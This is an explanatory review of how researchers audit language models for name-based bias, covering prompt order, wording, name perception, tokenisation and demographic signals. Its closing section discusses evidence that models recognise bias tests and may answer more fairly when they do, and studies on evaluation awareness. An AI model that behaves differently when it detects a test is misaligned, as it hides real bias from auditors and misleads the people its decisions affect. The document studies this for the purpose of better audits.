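Randomising the order of candidates prevents a model's tendency to choose the first one listed from favouring either group on average, but that tendency can still hide a preference between names. Suppose that changing a candidate's name from Lakisha to Emily doubles the odds that the model chooses that candidate. The more strongly the model favours first place, the smaller the resulting gap in selection rates.

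| Odds for the first name | Chance of choosing Lakisha when first | Chance of choosing Emily when first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 2.49 to 1 | 71% | 83% | 12 points |
| 22.08 to 1 | 96% | 98% | 2 points |

The name has the same effect on the odds in every row, but a researcher who compared only the percentages would think the last model was the fairest. In audits of hiring, lending and medical triage, Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured. Outside a test, the order may not be random. For example, an employer who always lists applicants alphabetically could favor people called Adams.

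Bhetwal and colleagues also found that the models' preferences depended heavily on the sentence. For example, the models chose more female names than average for the sentence about a recent fight with a spouse. The 30 sentences describe different situations in the same grammatical form, so this dependence is not strictly a template artefact. Some of it is sensible, since a name popular in the 1980s is a good guess for a sentence about someone's 45th birthday.

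The paper's abstract states that the models prefer white-sounding names, but the estimates for race are in that direction in only three of the five models. The versions of Llama and Gemma named in the methods also differ from those named in the results, so it is unclear exactly which models those estimates describe.

Whether a prompt presents one person or two can matter as much as the order. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) converted existing benchmarks so that a model either judged one group at a time or chose between two. In one benchmark, the model decides who should receive some advantage. When Llama 3.1 70B judged women and men separately, the gap was about zero. When it had to choose between them, the share of choices for women was 77 points higher than the share for men. Across the ten main models, the gap in forced choices ranged from 3 to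 77 points, always in favour of women.

These prompts deliberately left out the information needed to decide. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added it, the difference between the two ways of asking was no longer significant. The 77 points therefore measure what Llama does when it has to break a tie, and the effect may be much smaller when applicants' qualifications differ.

Marcuzzi and colleagues also tried 54 wordings on a subset of models and benchmarks. Telling a model to reason step by step made its preferences more consistent across wordings, but in forced choices it usually made them stronger as well. The instruction widened Llama's gap from 24 points to 77.

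### One template or many

A researcher with a limited budget can use one prompt for many cases or spread the same number of responses over many prompts. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) measured how much this choice matters. They wrote 401 templates that varied the task, the model's assigned role, the perspective, the emotional tone and the wording. They combined these with 200 stereotypical statements, such as claims about an ethnic or religious group, and collected a total of 641,600 responses from eight models.

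For the budget comparison, Gan and colleagues used the 360 templates that produced a clear choice and treated their average as the correct score. They then drew 10,000 small audits from the stored responses, each with 200 responses per model.

| How the audit spent 200 responses | Average error (percentage points) | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 | 20.6% |
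| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| Equal weight to 18 types of prompt | 1.75 | 5.5% |

Spreading the responses over many templates reduced the error by more than 80% at no extra cost. Careful balancing added little, so researchers can choose templates at random. Intermediate designs fell in between, with an average error of 6.28 points for four types of prompt and 3.80 for nine.

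The 10.63-point error includes the effect of differences in task as well as wording, since a single template can't cover both templates that have the model complete a sentence and those that have it give a rating in the role of a policy maker. In a separate experiment, Gan and colleagues isolated wording with five equivalent questions. Models changed their answer about a statement 10.5% of the time on average when given any three of these questions, compared with 6.3% when given an identical question three times. More than half of the apparent effect of wording was therefore inconsistency that occurs even when the wording stays the same. The remaining difference of about 4 points has a 95% interval from 1 to 7.5.

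The same five questions changed each model's overall score by 5 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models mostly stayed the same. Changing the task affected the ranking more. When Gan and colleagues put the same 200 statements into four styles of benchmark, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed places at least once.

### Results that survive rewording

Some biases persist when the wording changes. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tests for this by asking a question 30 times, then 30 more times within a realistic scenario, and calls a preference deep if it persists. For example, one model always named the monarch when asked for a random popular butterfly, and the preference persisted when the question was about a birthday invitation.

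Social biases can be just as persistent. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of how models change their decisions about a moral dilemma after learning who one of the people is. Three new wordings, tried on six models and 20 dilemmas, changed the size of the effect, but in every wording models shifted against the person far more often than in the person's favour.

Rewording can also reveal whether a developer has trained a model to do well on a particular published prompt. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports such a check on two closed models that rated places on questions such as how smart the residents are. Lower bias under the original wording alone would suggest such training, and neither model showed that pattern. In four of the five versions of the prompt, all but the one with the rating scale reversed, GPT-6 Luna rated people as less intelligent where infant mortality was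 higher.

None of these three papers tests names, and much of the other evidence on wording and format doesn't either.

| Study | What the researchers varied | How the prompt indicated identity |
|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues | Wording | Names mixed with gendered phrases in one task, gendered words or group labels in three |
| Selvam and colleagues | Wording and choice of sentences | Pronouns and gendered words |
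| Tang and colleagues | Answer format | Names in some BBQ questions, descriptions of groups in the rest |
| Merzlyakova and colleagues | Answer format | Names and labels, scored separately |
| Bhetwal and colleagues | Situation and order | Names |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Order and way of asking | Names |
| Marcuzzi and colleagues | One group or two, wording | Mainly group labels and stereotypes |
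| Gan and colleagues | Task, role, perspective, tone and wording | Group labels |

Only three of these studies report separate results for names, and two of those used small open models. There is fairly good evidence that format and order affect name-based scores. It is much less certain how much rewording alone changes the gap between two groups of names in a leading model.

### When dependence on context is real

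A score that changes with the prompt is not necessarily wrong. Merzlyakova and colleagues argue that their results do not make gender bias a mere artefact of measurement, because a model can behave differently in different formats. Mistral 7B, for example, may stereotype people when it has to pick an option but avoid choosing when it can write freely. *Bias and Volatility* (2024) similarly criticises earlier measures for failing to reflect how inconsistent models are across contexts.

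This reply is persuasive when the formats correspond to different uses. One employer might ask a model to score applicants individually and another might ask it to choose between them, and each needs to know how the model behaves in their own case. The reply is less persuasive when the change is from "is" to "was", because it makes little sense to describe a model as biased against women only in the past tense. A rewording can also make the purpose of the test more obvious, which *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found can change the result by itself.

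Even a trivial effect of wording can matter in a product that always uses the same prompt. Suppose the four gaps for the office clerk (6, 1, −2 and 3 points) came from the larger sample, so that most of the variation is real. The average gap is 2 points, but if a hiring product uses only the first wording, all its applicants face the 6-point gap.

A chatbot is different because its users write their own prompts. If the four wordings made up 10%, 20%, 60% and 10% of requests, the average gap in use would be −0.1 points, whereas a test that weighted them equally would give 2 points. The developer should still publish the spread as well as the average, since the 6-point gap would apply to one request in ten.

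The best remedy is therefore to sample prompts from actual use, weight them by how often they occur, and report how much the gap varies from prompt to prompt. None of the studies in the table did this. Gan and colleagues state that their equal weights reflect coverage, not how often people use each kind of prompt. Even an audit with an error of 1.86 points could therefore be far from the average in a particular product. Developers have the records to draw such a sample, but outside researchers usually don't. For a hiring tool, an outside auditor would need only the vendor's exact prompt, its answer format and the order in which it lists applicants.

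## Experiments that change the names or replace them with other signals

Researchers can also change how a prompt signals a person's group while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. If a model favours Emily Walsh over Lakisha Washington because of race, it should also favour Claire Becker over Tanisha Jefferson, and respond similarly when the prompt states each applicant's race. If the gap appears with only one pair of names, something else about those names may have caused it.

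### What people infer from a name

A name-swap test works as intended only if the reader connects the name with the group the researcher has in mind. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, tested this on 7,881 people in the United States. He chose 200 first names, mostly from New York birth records that show the mother's race and education. Each respondent saw 20 names and typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each one. Some saw only first names, and others also saw surnames.

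On average, respondents perceived the Black names as Black 74.7% of the time. For the quarter of these names given by mothers with the least education, which includes DaShawn and Tanisha, the figure was 91.8%. For the quarter given by mothers with the most education, which includes Jalen and Nia, it was 59.5%. Surnames also affected how respondents perceived race.

| Surname shown | Black first names perceived as Black | White first names perceived as white |
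|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| Typical of the same group | 82.5% | 92.4% |
| Typical of the other group | 66.5% | 67.9% |

The surnames Washington and Walsh are both strong signals of race. In the 2000 census, 90% of people named Washington were Black and 96% of people named Walsh were white. But only nine of the 1,000 most common American surnames belong mostly to Black people, so a surname alone seldom signals that someone is Black. Gaddis describes an audit that paired generic or white-sounding first names with Black surnames and found no discrimination. Judging by the last row of the table, many employers may have thought all the applicants were white.

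When a name signals race weakly, the measured gap shrinks even if the reader's behaviour stays the same. Suppose an employer calls back applicants they believe to be Black 5 percentage points less often than others, and never mistakes a white-sounding name for a Black one. An audit would find a gap of 4.6 points if the employer recognised the Black applicants' names as Black 91.8% of the time, but only 3.0 points if the employer did so 59.5% of the time. Gaddis counted 89 audits since 1970 that used names to signal race. Fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names, and more than a third reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a list published in 2005.

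Choosing the most recognisable names creates a different problem, because they often suggest a lower social class. In New York, about 92% of children called DaQuan and about 92% of those called Jabari had Black mothers. But 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. An audit that used DaQuan might find a larger gap because employers recognise the name as Black more often, because they assume the applicant grew up poor, or both.

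Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, ran five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 combinations of first name and surname. On average, respondents thought that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. In one survey, the researchers told respondents what degree the person had. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names, although the gap was much smaller for Ivy League degrees.

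Bertrand and Mullainathan, by contrast, found little evidence that the employers in their experiment inferred class from names. Both findings could be right, since people may link a name to a class when asked to in a survey but not act on that link when they read a résumé.

Names can signal both race and class, and how much this matters depends on the claim being made. An applicant named Lakisha Washington loses the interview whether the employer objects to her race or to the class her name suggests. But if class explains the gap, the result may not apply to Black applicants whose names don't suggest the same class, such as Jabari. Matching names on perceived class wouldn't fully solve this. If readers assume that someone is poor because they think she is Black, that assumption is part of racial discrimination, and a test with matched names would leave it out.

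Names also carry other information. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and ratings of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 first names. The ratings of these characteristics varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. Johfre (2020) studied 228 American names and found that most strongly signal age and that people are much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as white. The perceived ages were a poor match for the average birth years of people with those names. A researcher who matches names by birth year could therefore still compare a white applicant who seems 60 with a Black applicant who seems 25.

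### The objection to inferring identity from names

The meaning of a name also depends on where the reader lives. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, note that Andrea and Nicola tend to be boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany, and that Germans associate Kevin with a lower social class.

Gautam and colleagues object more generally to using names to infer a person's race or gender. Only the person can say what their identity is, so researchers can't know how often such inferences are wrong unless they ask. They cite a survey of nearly 20,000 social-science authors that compared people's own answers with the guesses of software tools. The tools' overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%. People who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African were misclassified 55–75% of the time, but those who identified as white, Chinese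 or Korean less than 10% of the time. Non-binary people almost always get a wrong label because most tools offer only "male" and "female".

*What's in a Name?*, a commentary on this kind of software, attributes the uneven errors partly to the names themselves. Some are rare, some are common in several groups, and some lose information when written in Roman letters. For this reason, software misgenders Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean people more often than Indian or Japanese people.

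The objection is strongest against studies that sort real people into groups by name. It applies less to name-swap audits, which depend on the reader perceiving a race from a name like Lakisha, whatever the race of the people who have that name. Gautam and colleagues accept that names may be a more valid measure of perception than of identity.

However, an audit that relies on distinctive names covers only part of a group. Gaddis reports that 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did. Most had names such as Anthony, Ashley or Joshua. If a hiring model penalised names like Lakisha but did not respond to any other sign of race, most Black applicants would be unaffected.

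A researcher who draws names at random from a long list will mostly test rare names. Gautam and colleagues cite a study of a century of Israeli records in which names with more than 100 bearers made up less than 3% of distinct first names but covered 91% of the population.

### One token or several

The names in a name-swap pair can differ in how a language model represents them as well as in what they suggest about a person. Before the model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own embedding. Common words and names usually get a single token, while rarer ones, which may include names that seem ordinary to people, are built from fragments. For example, a tokeniser may represent Emily as one token and Emilee as two, "Emi" and "lee".

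In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) examined whether the number of tokens in a name affects a model's behaviour. Across 5,748 American first names, they found that BERT's tokeniser was more likely to keep white names and men's names whole. They then chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race, gender and number of tokens. They put these names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations in which the right answer did not depend on the name.

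For each name, An and Rudinger recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer over the right one when the wrong answer contained a particular word. With the name Nichelle, for example, the model chose 183 of 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent", or about 3.4%. They repeated this for hundreds of words to build a profile of each name, then tested how well a simple rule could tell two groups of names apart by their profiles. If the model treated both groups alike, the rule would be right about half the time.

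The rule was almost always right for BERT. It perfectly separated Black women's names from white women's names when all of them were single tokens, so tokenisation could not explain the whole racial difference. It also separated names of the same race and gender that had different numbers of tokens. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were weaker.

These results show that the profiles differ consistently, but not that the differences are large or unfavourable. Each profile contains hundreds of words, so many tiny differences can be enough to separate two groups. Names with more tokens also tend to be rarer, so part of the apparent effect of tokenisation may come from rarity. Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames dealt with that problem by including a separate list of rare surnames.

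Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, repeated the count on a much larger scale. They checked 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter register, against the tokenisers of 12 recent models. Only 23,095 names, or 4.6%, were a single token in at least one tokeniser, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. To compare groups, they used 7,469 names that were fairly common and clearly associated with one race and one gender.

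| Group associated with the name | One token in at least one tokeniser | One token in all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| White women | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Asian men | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Asian women | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| Hispanic men | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Hispanic women | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Black men | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Black women | 12.1% | 1.4% |

The middle column counts a name if any of the 12 tokenisers keeps it whole, so the rate in a particular model may be much lower. The table also counts each name once, however many people have it. After Nayeem and Rafiei accounted for name length and frequency among voters, Black names still had less than half the odds of being a single token that white names had.

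They next tested whether the tokenisation of a person's name is related to how a model assesses that person. They made 200 pairs of names, each with one name that was a single token in three open models and one that was two or three tokens. The names in a pair were associated with the same race and gender group to a similar degree, and were similar in frequency and length. The prompt presented a patient or an applicant for a fellowship, job or loan, and ended with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with one adjective describing them.

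Instead of waiting for the answer, Nayeem and Rafiei looked at a layer partway through the model's calculations and estimated which adjectives it was leaning towards. Each adjective had a weight. For fellowships, "excellent" counted 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. The score was the sum of each adjective's probability times its weight:

score = Σ probability of adjective × weight of adjective

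The table gives the average score for single-token names minus the average for split names, in 100 pairs that the researchers had not used to design the measure. For patients, a higher score means more concern about their health.

| Where measured | Fellowship | Hiring | Health | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, middle layer | 0.366 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middle layer | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
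| Ministral 3B, middle layer | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
| Average of the three, middle layer | 0.131 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.051 |
| Average of the three, final output | −0.027 | −0.100 | −0.213 | 0.081 |

The paper emphasises the averages, but Qwen accounts for more than 90% of each one. An average of 0.131 describes three models poorly when two of them are at 0.026 and 0.001. The last row matters more to anyone who uses these models. It shows that by the time the models were ready to produce an adjective, the fellowship gap was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the hiring and health gaps had reversed. The middle-layer result is therefore not evidence that a hiring tool would favour Emily over Emilee.

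Matching the names also does not prove that tokenisation caused the differences. Nayeem and Rafiei matched them on how many Florida voters have each name, but could not observe how often each name appears in the models' training text. Two names might each belong to 500 voters, but if one is also the name of a film star, it will appear far more often in text. That would make it more likely to get its own token and would give the model more text about it to learn from. The star's fame could then explain both the single token and the favourable adjectives. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge this and claim only that tokenisation predicts the differences.

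Another experiment shifted the models' internal representations of two names, moving one towards adjectives such as "competent" and the other away from them. The models' later choice between the two people changed in the expected direction for 595 of 600 combinations of name pair and model. This shows that the internal direction can influence a decision, but not that splitting a name into several tokens shifts its representation along that direction. A more direct test would give a model the same name both as one token and as several, although a split "Emily" would itself be rare in the model's training data.

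An auditor could choose only names with the same number of tokens, but few Black women's names are single tokens, so a list restricted to single-token names would be unrepresentative. An and Rudinger also point out that finding a technical cause would not remove the unfairness.

### Names compared with dialect, chat history and labels

Even a perfect list of names would test only one way a model can learn about someone's race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four such ways in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asked whether to seek medical care, what starting salary to request, or whether treatment they had experienced was illegal. The right answer did not depend on race or gender. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 had to answer with yes, no or a dollar amount.

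Each prompt signalled the user's race in one of these ways:

- Name: a note in the chatbot's memory gave the user's first name. The researchers used three lists of 200 names, with 50 for each combination of Black or white and male or female.
- Dialect: GPT-5 nano translated the request into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked the translations. "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss".
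- Chat history: the prompt began with an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real Black or white American.
- Label: a memory note stated the user's race, gender or both.

For each prompt, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much the signal shifted the average answer compared with the same prompt without the signal. They then correlated these shifts across prompts.

| Signals compared | Average correlation of shifts |
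|---|---|
| Two lists of names for the same race | 0.99 |
| Two sources of chat history for the same race | 0.92 |
| Names and labels for the same race | 0.84 |
| Chat history and other signals for the same race | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other signals for Black users | 0.49 |
| Black names and white names | 0.99 |

The last row shows that Black and white names shifted the answers in almost exactly the same way, so most of the shift came from adding a memory note with any name in it. The 0.99 in the first row therefore means that having a name had a similar effect across the three lists, not that the lists detect the same racial bias. In all three, the race suggested by the name made almost no difference.

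The kind of signal affected salary recommendations more than the race it indicated. In a smaller set of repeated runs, GPT-5.2's average recommendation ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 depending on the kind of signal. In the main experiment, its average recommendations for Black and white users never differed by more than 1.8% when the kind of signal was the same.

Tonneau and colleagues then checked whether the same group got higher salaries or more yes answers with every signal. The next table shows the lowest and highest results across signals for each task and model. A positive figure means a higher average for Black users.

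| Model | Health advice | Legal advice | Salary advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −0.7% to 7.7% | −4.1% to 2.4% | −0.1% to 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.7% to 2.5% | −5.0% to 0.0% | −0.6% to 1.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.1% to 7.5% | −1.6% to 6.3% | −8.0% to 0.6% |

At least two signals pointed in opposite directions, with non-overlapping confidence intervals, in eight of the nine combinations (all except health advice from OLMo). The same was true of gender in eight of nine. An auditor who used only chat history could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who used only labels.

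The count of eight overstates the disagreement, because with millions of prompts a very small difference can be statistically significant. For Llama's legal advice, the highest figure rounds to 0.0%, so one of the two "opposite" results was practically no difference. Only three of the eight reversals (Llama's health advice and the legal advice from GPT-5.2 and OLMo) include a difference of at least 1% in each direction.

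Tonneau and colleagues also estimate that an audit using a single signal would get the direction of the racial gap wrong 32.4% of the time, treating the direction most signals show as correct. This figure is doubtful. In two of the nine combinations, five of the eight results disagreed with the supposed majority, which is impossible if there are only two directions. They probably counted "no clear difference" as a third outcome, in which case some of the 32.4% are audits that found no clear difference, not audits that got the direction wrong.

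### Whether the models noticed the signal

To find out why the signals disagreed, Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. The next table gives the share of prompts with a Black signal that each model classified as Black.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
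| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| Names such as Jamarcus and Laquanda | 11.2% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Names such as Cedric and Octavia | 4.7% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Names such as Jerome and Natasha | 4.7% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Chat history, two sources | 0.1% and 1.7% | 0.2% and 0.2% | 0.0% |

Black names led Llama and GPT-5.2 to the intended classification in only 4.7% to 35.6% of cases. The choice of names partly explains this. The list with the lowest rates, from Elder and Hayes, includes Jerome and Maurice, which had failed Bertrand and Mullainathan's check in Chicago. But even the most distinctive list produced far lower rates than the 75% Gaddis found among people who saw only a first name. The comparison is rough because his respondents judged names by themselves, while the models judged a whole request for advice.

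A model's stated guess also doesn't reliably show what influences its answers. OLMo never classified a user as Black on the basis of dialect, yet dialect produced its largest differences, including an 8% lower salary. It may have responded to the grammar and vocabulary without connecting them to race. The experiment compared dialect only with standard English, so it can't separate a reaction to Black speech from a reaction to any non-standard English.

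The models' guesses were still related to some answers. After accounting for the prompt and its reading level, GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more when it classified the user as Black than when it classified the user as white. The difference between the actual Black and white signals was only $238. The $1,239 difference is a correlation, because the researchers could randomise the signal but not the model's guess. It was no longer statistically significant in an analysis with more controls for language.

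### What a null result on names can support

The more favourable of two reasonable readings of these experiments is that name tests are repeatable. Three lists with few names in common gave nearly the same results, rarely departing from the majority direction for race and never for gender. On this reading, the results from dialect and chat history are more erratic because those signals also change much else about the prompt. A chat history, for example, makes the prompt several times longer and may be about a different topic.

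The agreement with the majority is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because three of the signals in each vote were lists of names. These lists usually agreed with each other, so they strongly influenced the majority result. Tonneau and colleagues got the same disagreement rate when they gave more weight to precise results, but that method also favours names, which made up well over half of the prompts.

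The less favourable reading is that name tests are repeatable partly because the models seldom respond to the race that a name suggests. Suppose a model recommends $1,000 less to users it takes to be Black, and never makes that guess about a user with a white name. If it made that guess for 8.6% of users with Black names, GPT-5.2's lowest rate, the average gap would be $86, or about 0.1% of a $90,000 salary. With labels instead of names, the gap would be $993. The name test would show almost no gap even though the model recommended $1,000 less to some users.

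Both readings can be true. A null result with several good name lists is fair evidence that names make little difference in prompts of that kind. It provides little evidence about how a model responds when a user's dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement indicates their race. Haq and Saldías (2026, *Dialect vs Demographics*) likewise found that stating an identity and writing in a dialect shifted the responses of two open models in different directions.

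An auditor should test the signals that the deployed system receives. Résumés include names unless someone removes them, and they seldom contain dialect, so names are a good signal for testing hiring tools, as are colleges, postcodes and memberships. A chatbot may have the user's name in its memory, but it also receives the user's writing style and earlier messages. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic signals and reporting the result for each one, with the range, instead of averaging them.

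It would also help to ask the model, in a separate run, which group it infers from each name. If the model almost never infers the intended group, the auditor should not present a null result as evidence of equal treatment by race. Adding a condition that states race explicitly can show whether the model responds to race itself. However, few real applicants or users state their race that way, and a prompt that does so for no apparent reason may look like a test.

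## Whether models act differently when they recognise a bias test

A name-swap pair can look like a test. An employer would almost never receive the same application, word for word, from both Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington. If a model sees the two side by side, it has only the names to compare. Many bias tests are also online, so models have probably trained on them and on discussions of which answers are fair.

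If a model is more careful in a test than in ordinary use, the test will understate its bias. Suppose a model gives Emily a 5-point advantage over Lakisha in real screening but treats them alike whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 89% of an audit's prompts, the audit will measure a gap of about half a point. If the model overcorrects when it recognises a test, it could seem to favour Lakisha. There is good evidence that models often recognise such tests, but very little evidence that this recognition hides name-based bias.

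### Telling tests from real use

When asked, current models can usually distinguish a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which was which. Their main score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open models also represent tests and real use differently in at least some of their internal layers.

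Asking a model whether it is being tested may make it suspect a test. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked. They did not measure whether models act differently when they notice a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards also can't show whether it recognised the test while it was answering.

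### Making gender more prominent in the prompt

*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, by Gao and Kreiss, examines how models behave, not whether they recognise a test. The researchers gave six open models short prompts about a person with a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair, and recorded how likely each model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they". Where the task allowed it, they wrote four versions of each prompt, with or without a benchmark-style instruction and with or without a mention of gender. For example, one version asked for the word that came to mind, while another asked for the "gendered pronoun".

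Gao and Kreiss measured the change between two versions by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" and halving the sum. If the probabilities go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 20%, 20% and 60%, the result is 0.5. The average change was about that large for most of the models. Mentioning gender generally had more effect than adding an instruction, although it hardly affected Llama 3.1 8B. The models moved away from "he" and towards "they", which would usually count as less biased. Gao and Kreiss also reworded two published benchmarks to make gender more prominent, which changed the bias scores significantly and sometimes reversed them.

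This is good evidence that a prompt's resemblance to a bias test can change the score. It is weaker evidence that models behave well because they know someone is testing them, since asking for a gendered pronoun also changes the question. Gao and Kreiss don't make that claim, and think ordinary learning from text could explain the results, because bias tests differ statistically from other writing. Under either explanation, developers can't assume the score will carry over to prompts that look different. But the experiment used attributes, not names, so it can't show how much a name-based score would change.

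An openly stated identity may have a similar effect. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave people and 11 open models descriptions that varied several characteristics at once, a method social scientists use partly to make a survey's purpose less obvious. Human respondents said they would be less close to people from mainly Muslim countries, but some models rated Syrians more favourably than Poles or Ukrainians. The models still showed bias against marginalised groups in other tasks, where the groups were less explicit. Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a group triggers the socially desirable answers that models learn in training. A person's name is a subtler signal than a group label, so the effect may be weaker in a name-swap test.

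### Appeals for money

In *FairFund-Bench*, the first of two large experiments with names, Lukk (2026) wrote 75 charitable appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, and combined them with names that suggest four races and two genders. Fourteen models rated the appeals individually from 1 to 5, ranked them in groups, and divided $10,000 among the people in each group.

| Compared with white names | Rating (points out of 5) | Ranking (positions) |
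|---|---|---|
| Black names | 0.09 higher | No clear difference |
| Hispanic names | 0.06 higher | 0.044 lower (interval includes zero) |
| Asian names | 0.05 higher | 0.067 lower |

The same models could therefore seem to favour Asian claimants or disadvantage them, depending on the task. Both effects are small. A drop of 0.067 positions equals losing one place in about one in 15 rankings.

For ranking and dividing money, Lukk compared obvious groups with disguised ones. In an obvious group, the appeals were identical except for the names. In a disguised group, each person also had a different story, such as a job loss or a broken-down car. To keep the comparison fair, the design rotated the races through the stories and the positions in the prompt:

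| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

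Each of the four races appears once with every story and once in every position. A sadder story or an earlier place in the list therefore helps them all equally on average across the set, although no single prompt contains a matched pair.

The disguise made a large difference to how the models divided the money.

| | Obvious groups | Disguised groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal splits when race varied (median model) | 100% | 2% |
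| Equal splits when gender varied (median model) | 100% | 28% |
| Average gap by race | $36 | $121 |
| Average gap by gender | $25 | $102 |

The $121 gap is about 5% of an equal share, which was $2,500 in the groups that varied race. The reason for someone's need mattered far more. People whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more than people who had partly caused it themselves.

Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the obvious groups as audits and given the socially desirable answer. Alternatively, he says, the prompts may just resemble bias tests in the models' training data, or an equal split may be the right answer when the appeals are otherwise identical. He notes that the models rarely split the money equally when only the cause of need differed, which suggests that they respond specifically to race and gender. But the cause of need, unlike a name, is a plausible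 reason to give someone more.

The increase from $36 to $121 also doesn't show by itself that the disguise exposed a hidden bias. These figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so random differences raise the average instead of cancelling out. Such differences can arise when a model weighs four different stories, but not when it always splits the money equally. If each amount in the disguised groups varied by about $500 for reasons unrelated to race, then with 120 groups per model the average gap would be about $50 or more even if names made no difference. The average also doesn't show which races received less.

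### Identical applications in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. They sent 40,726 requests to two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, and three closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The main tests combined Lukk's 40 full names with 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases from AgentFairBench. The models rated each one from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked applications in groups of four.

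The 36 planned comparisons covered three domains, three tasks and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female). None was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The reversal did not appear either. In hiring, the rating advantage for Black names was 0.047 points, about half of what Lukk had found, and the difference in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points. There was also no clear gap when the models submitted their decisions through software functions, as an automated hiring system might.

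Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the models recognised the rankings as tests by showing each model, in a new session, the request it had received earlier and asking what the request was for. Some questions offered five possible purposes, including a test of fairness, while others let the model answer in its own words.

| What differed among the four applications | Ranked all four equal | Called a fairness test when given options | Called a fairness or bias test in own words |
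|---|---|---|---|
| Race suggested by the name | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Hobby or neighbourhood, with names from one group | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Quality, and race suggested by the name | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The 70% is misleading because the models chose the fairness option about as often for the last row, where race and gender did not vary. Offering that option seems to have prompted the answer. The open answers are a better guide and indicate that the disguise worked, although they were classified by a simple keyword rule that nobody checked independently.

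Many name audits present one application at a time. The open answers are more reassuring for this format, because the models never described a single application as a fairness test in their own words. When given options, they chose that description at rates from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Based on the open answers, test recognition is a greater concern for side-by-side comparisons of identical applications than for single ones.

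### What a tie can show

The models tied applications when race varied, but they also tied every group in which the only relevant difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. Ties only when race varied would have suggested that the models were hiding a preference. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is the correct answer for applications that deserve equal priority.

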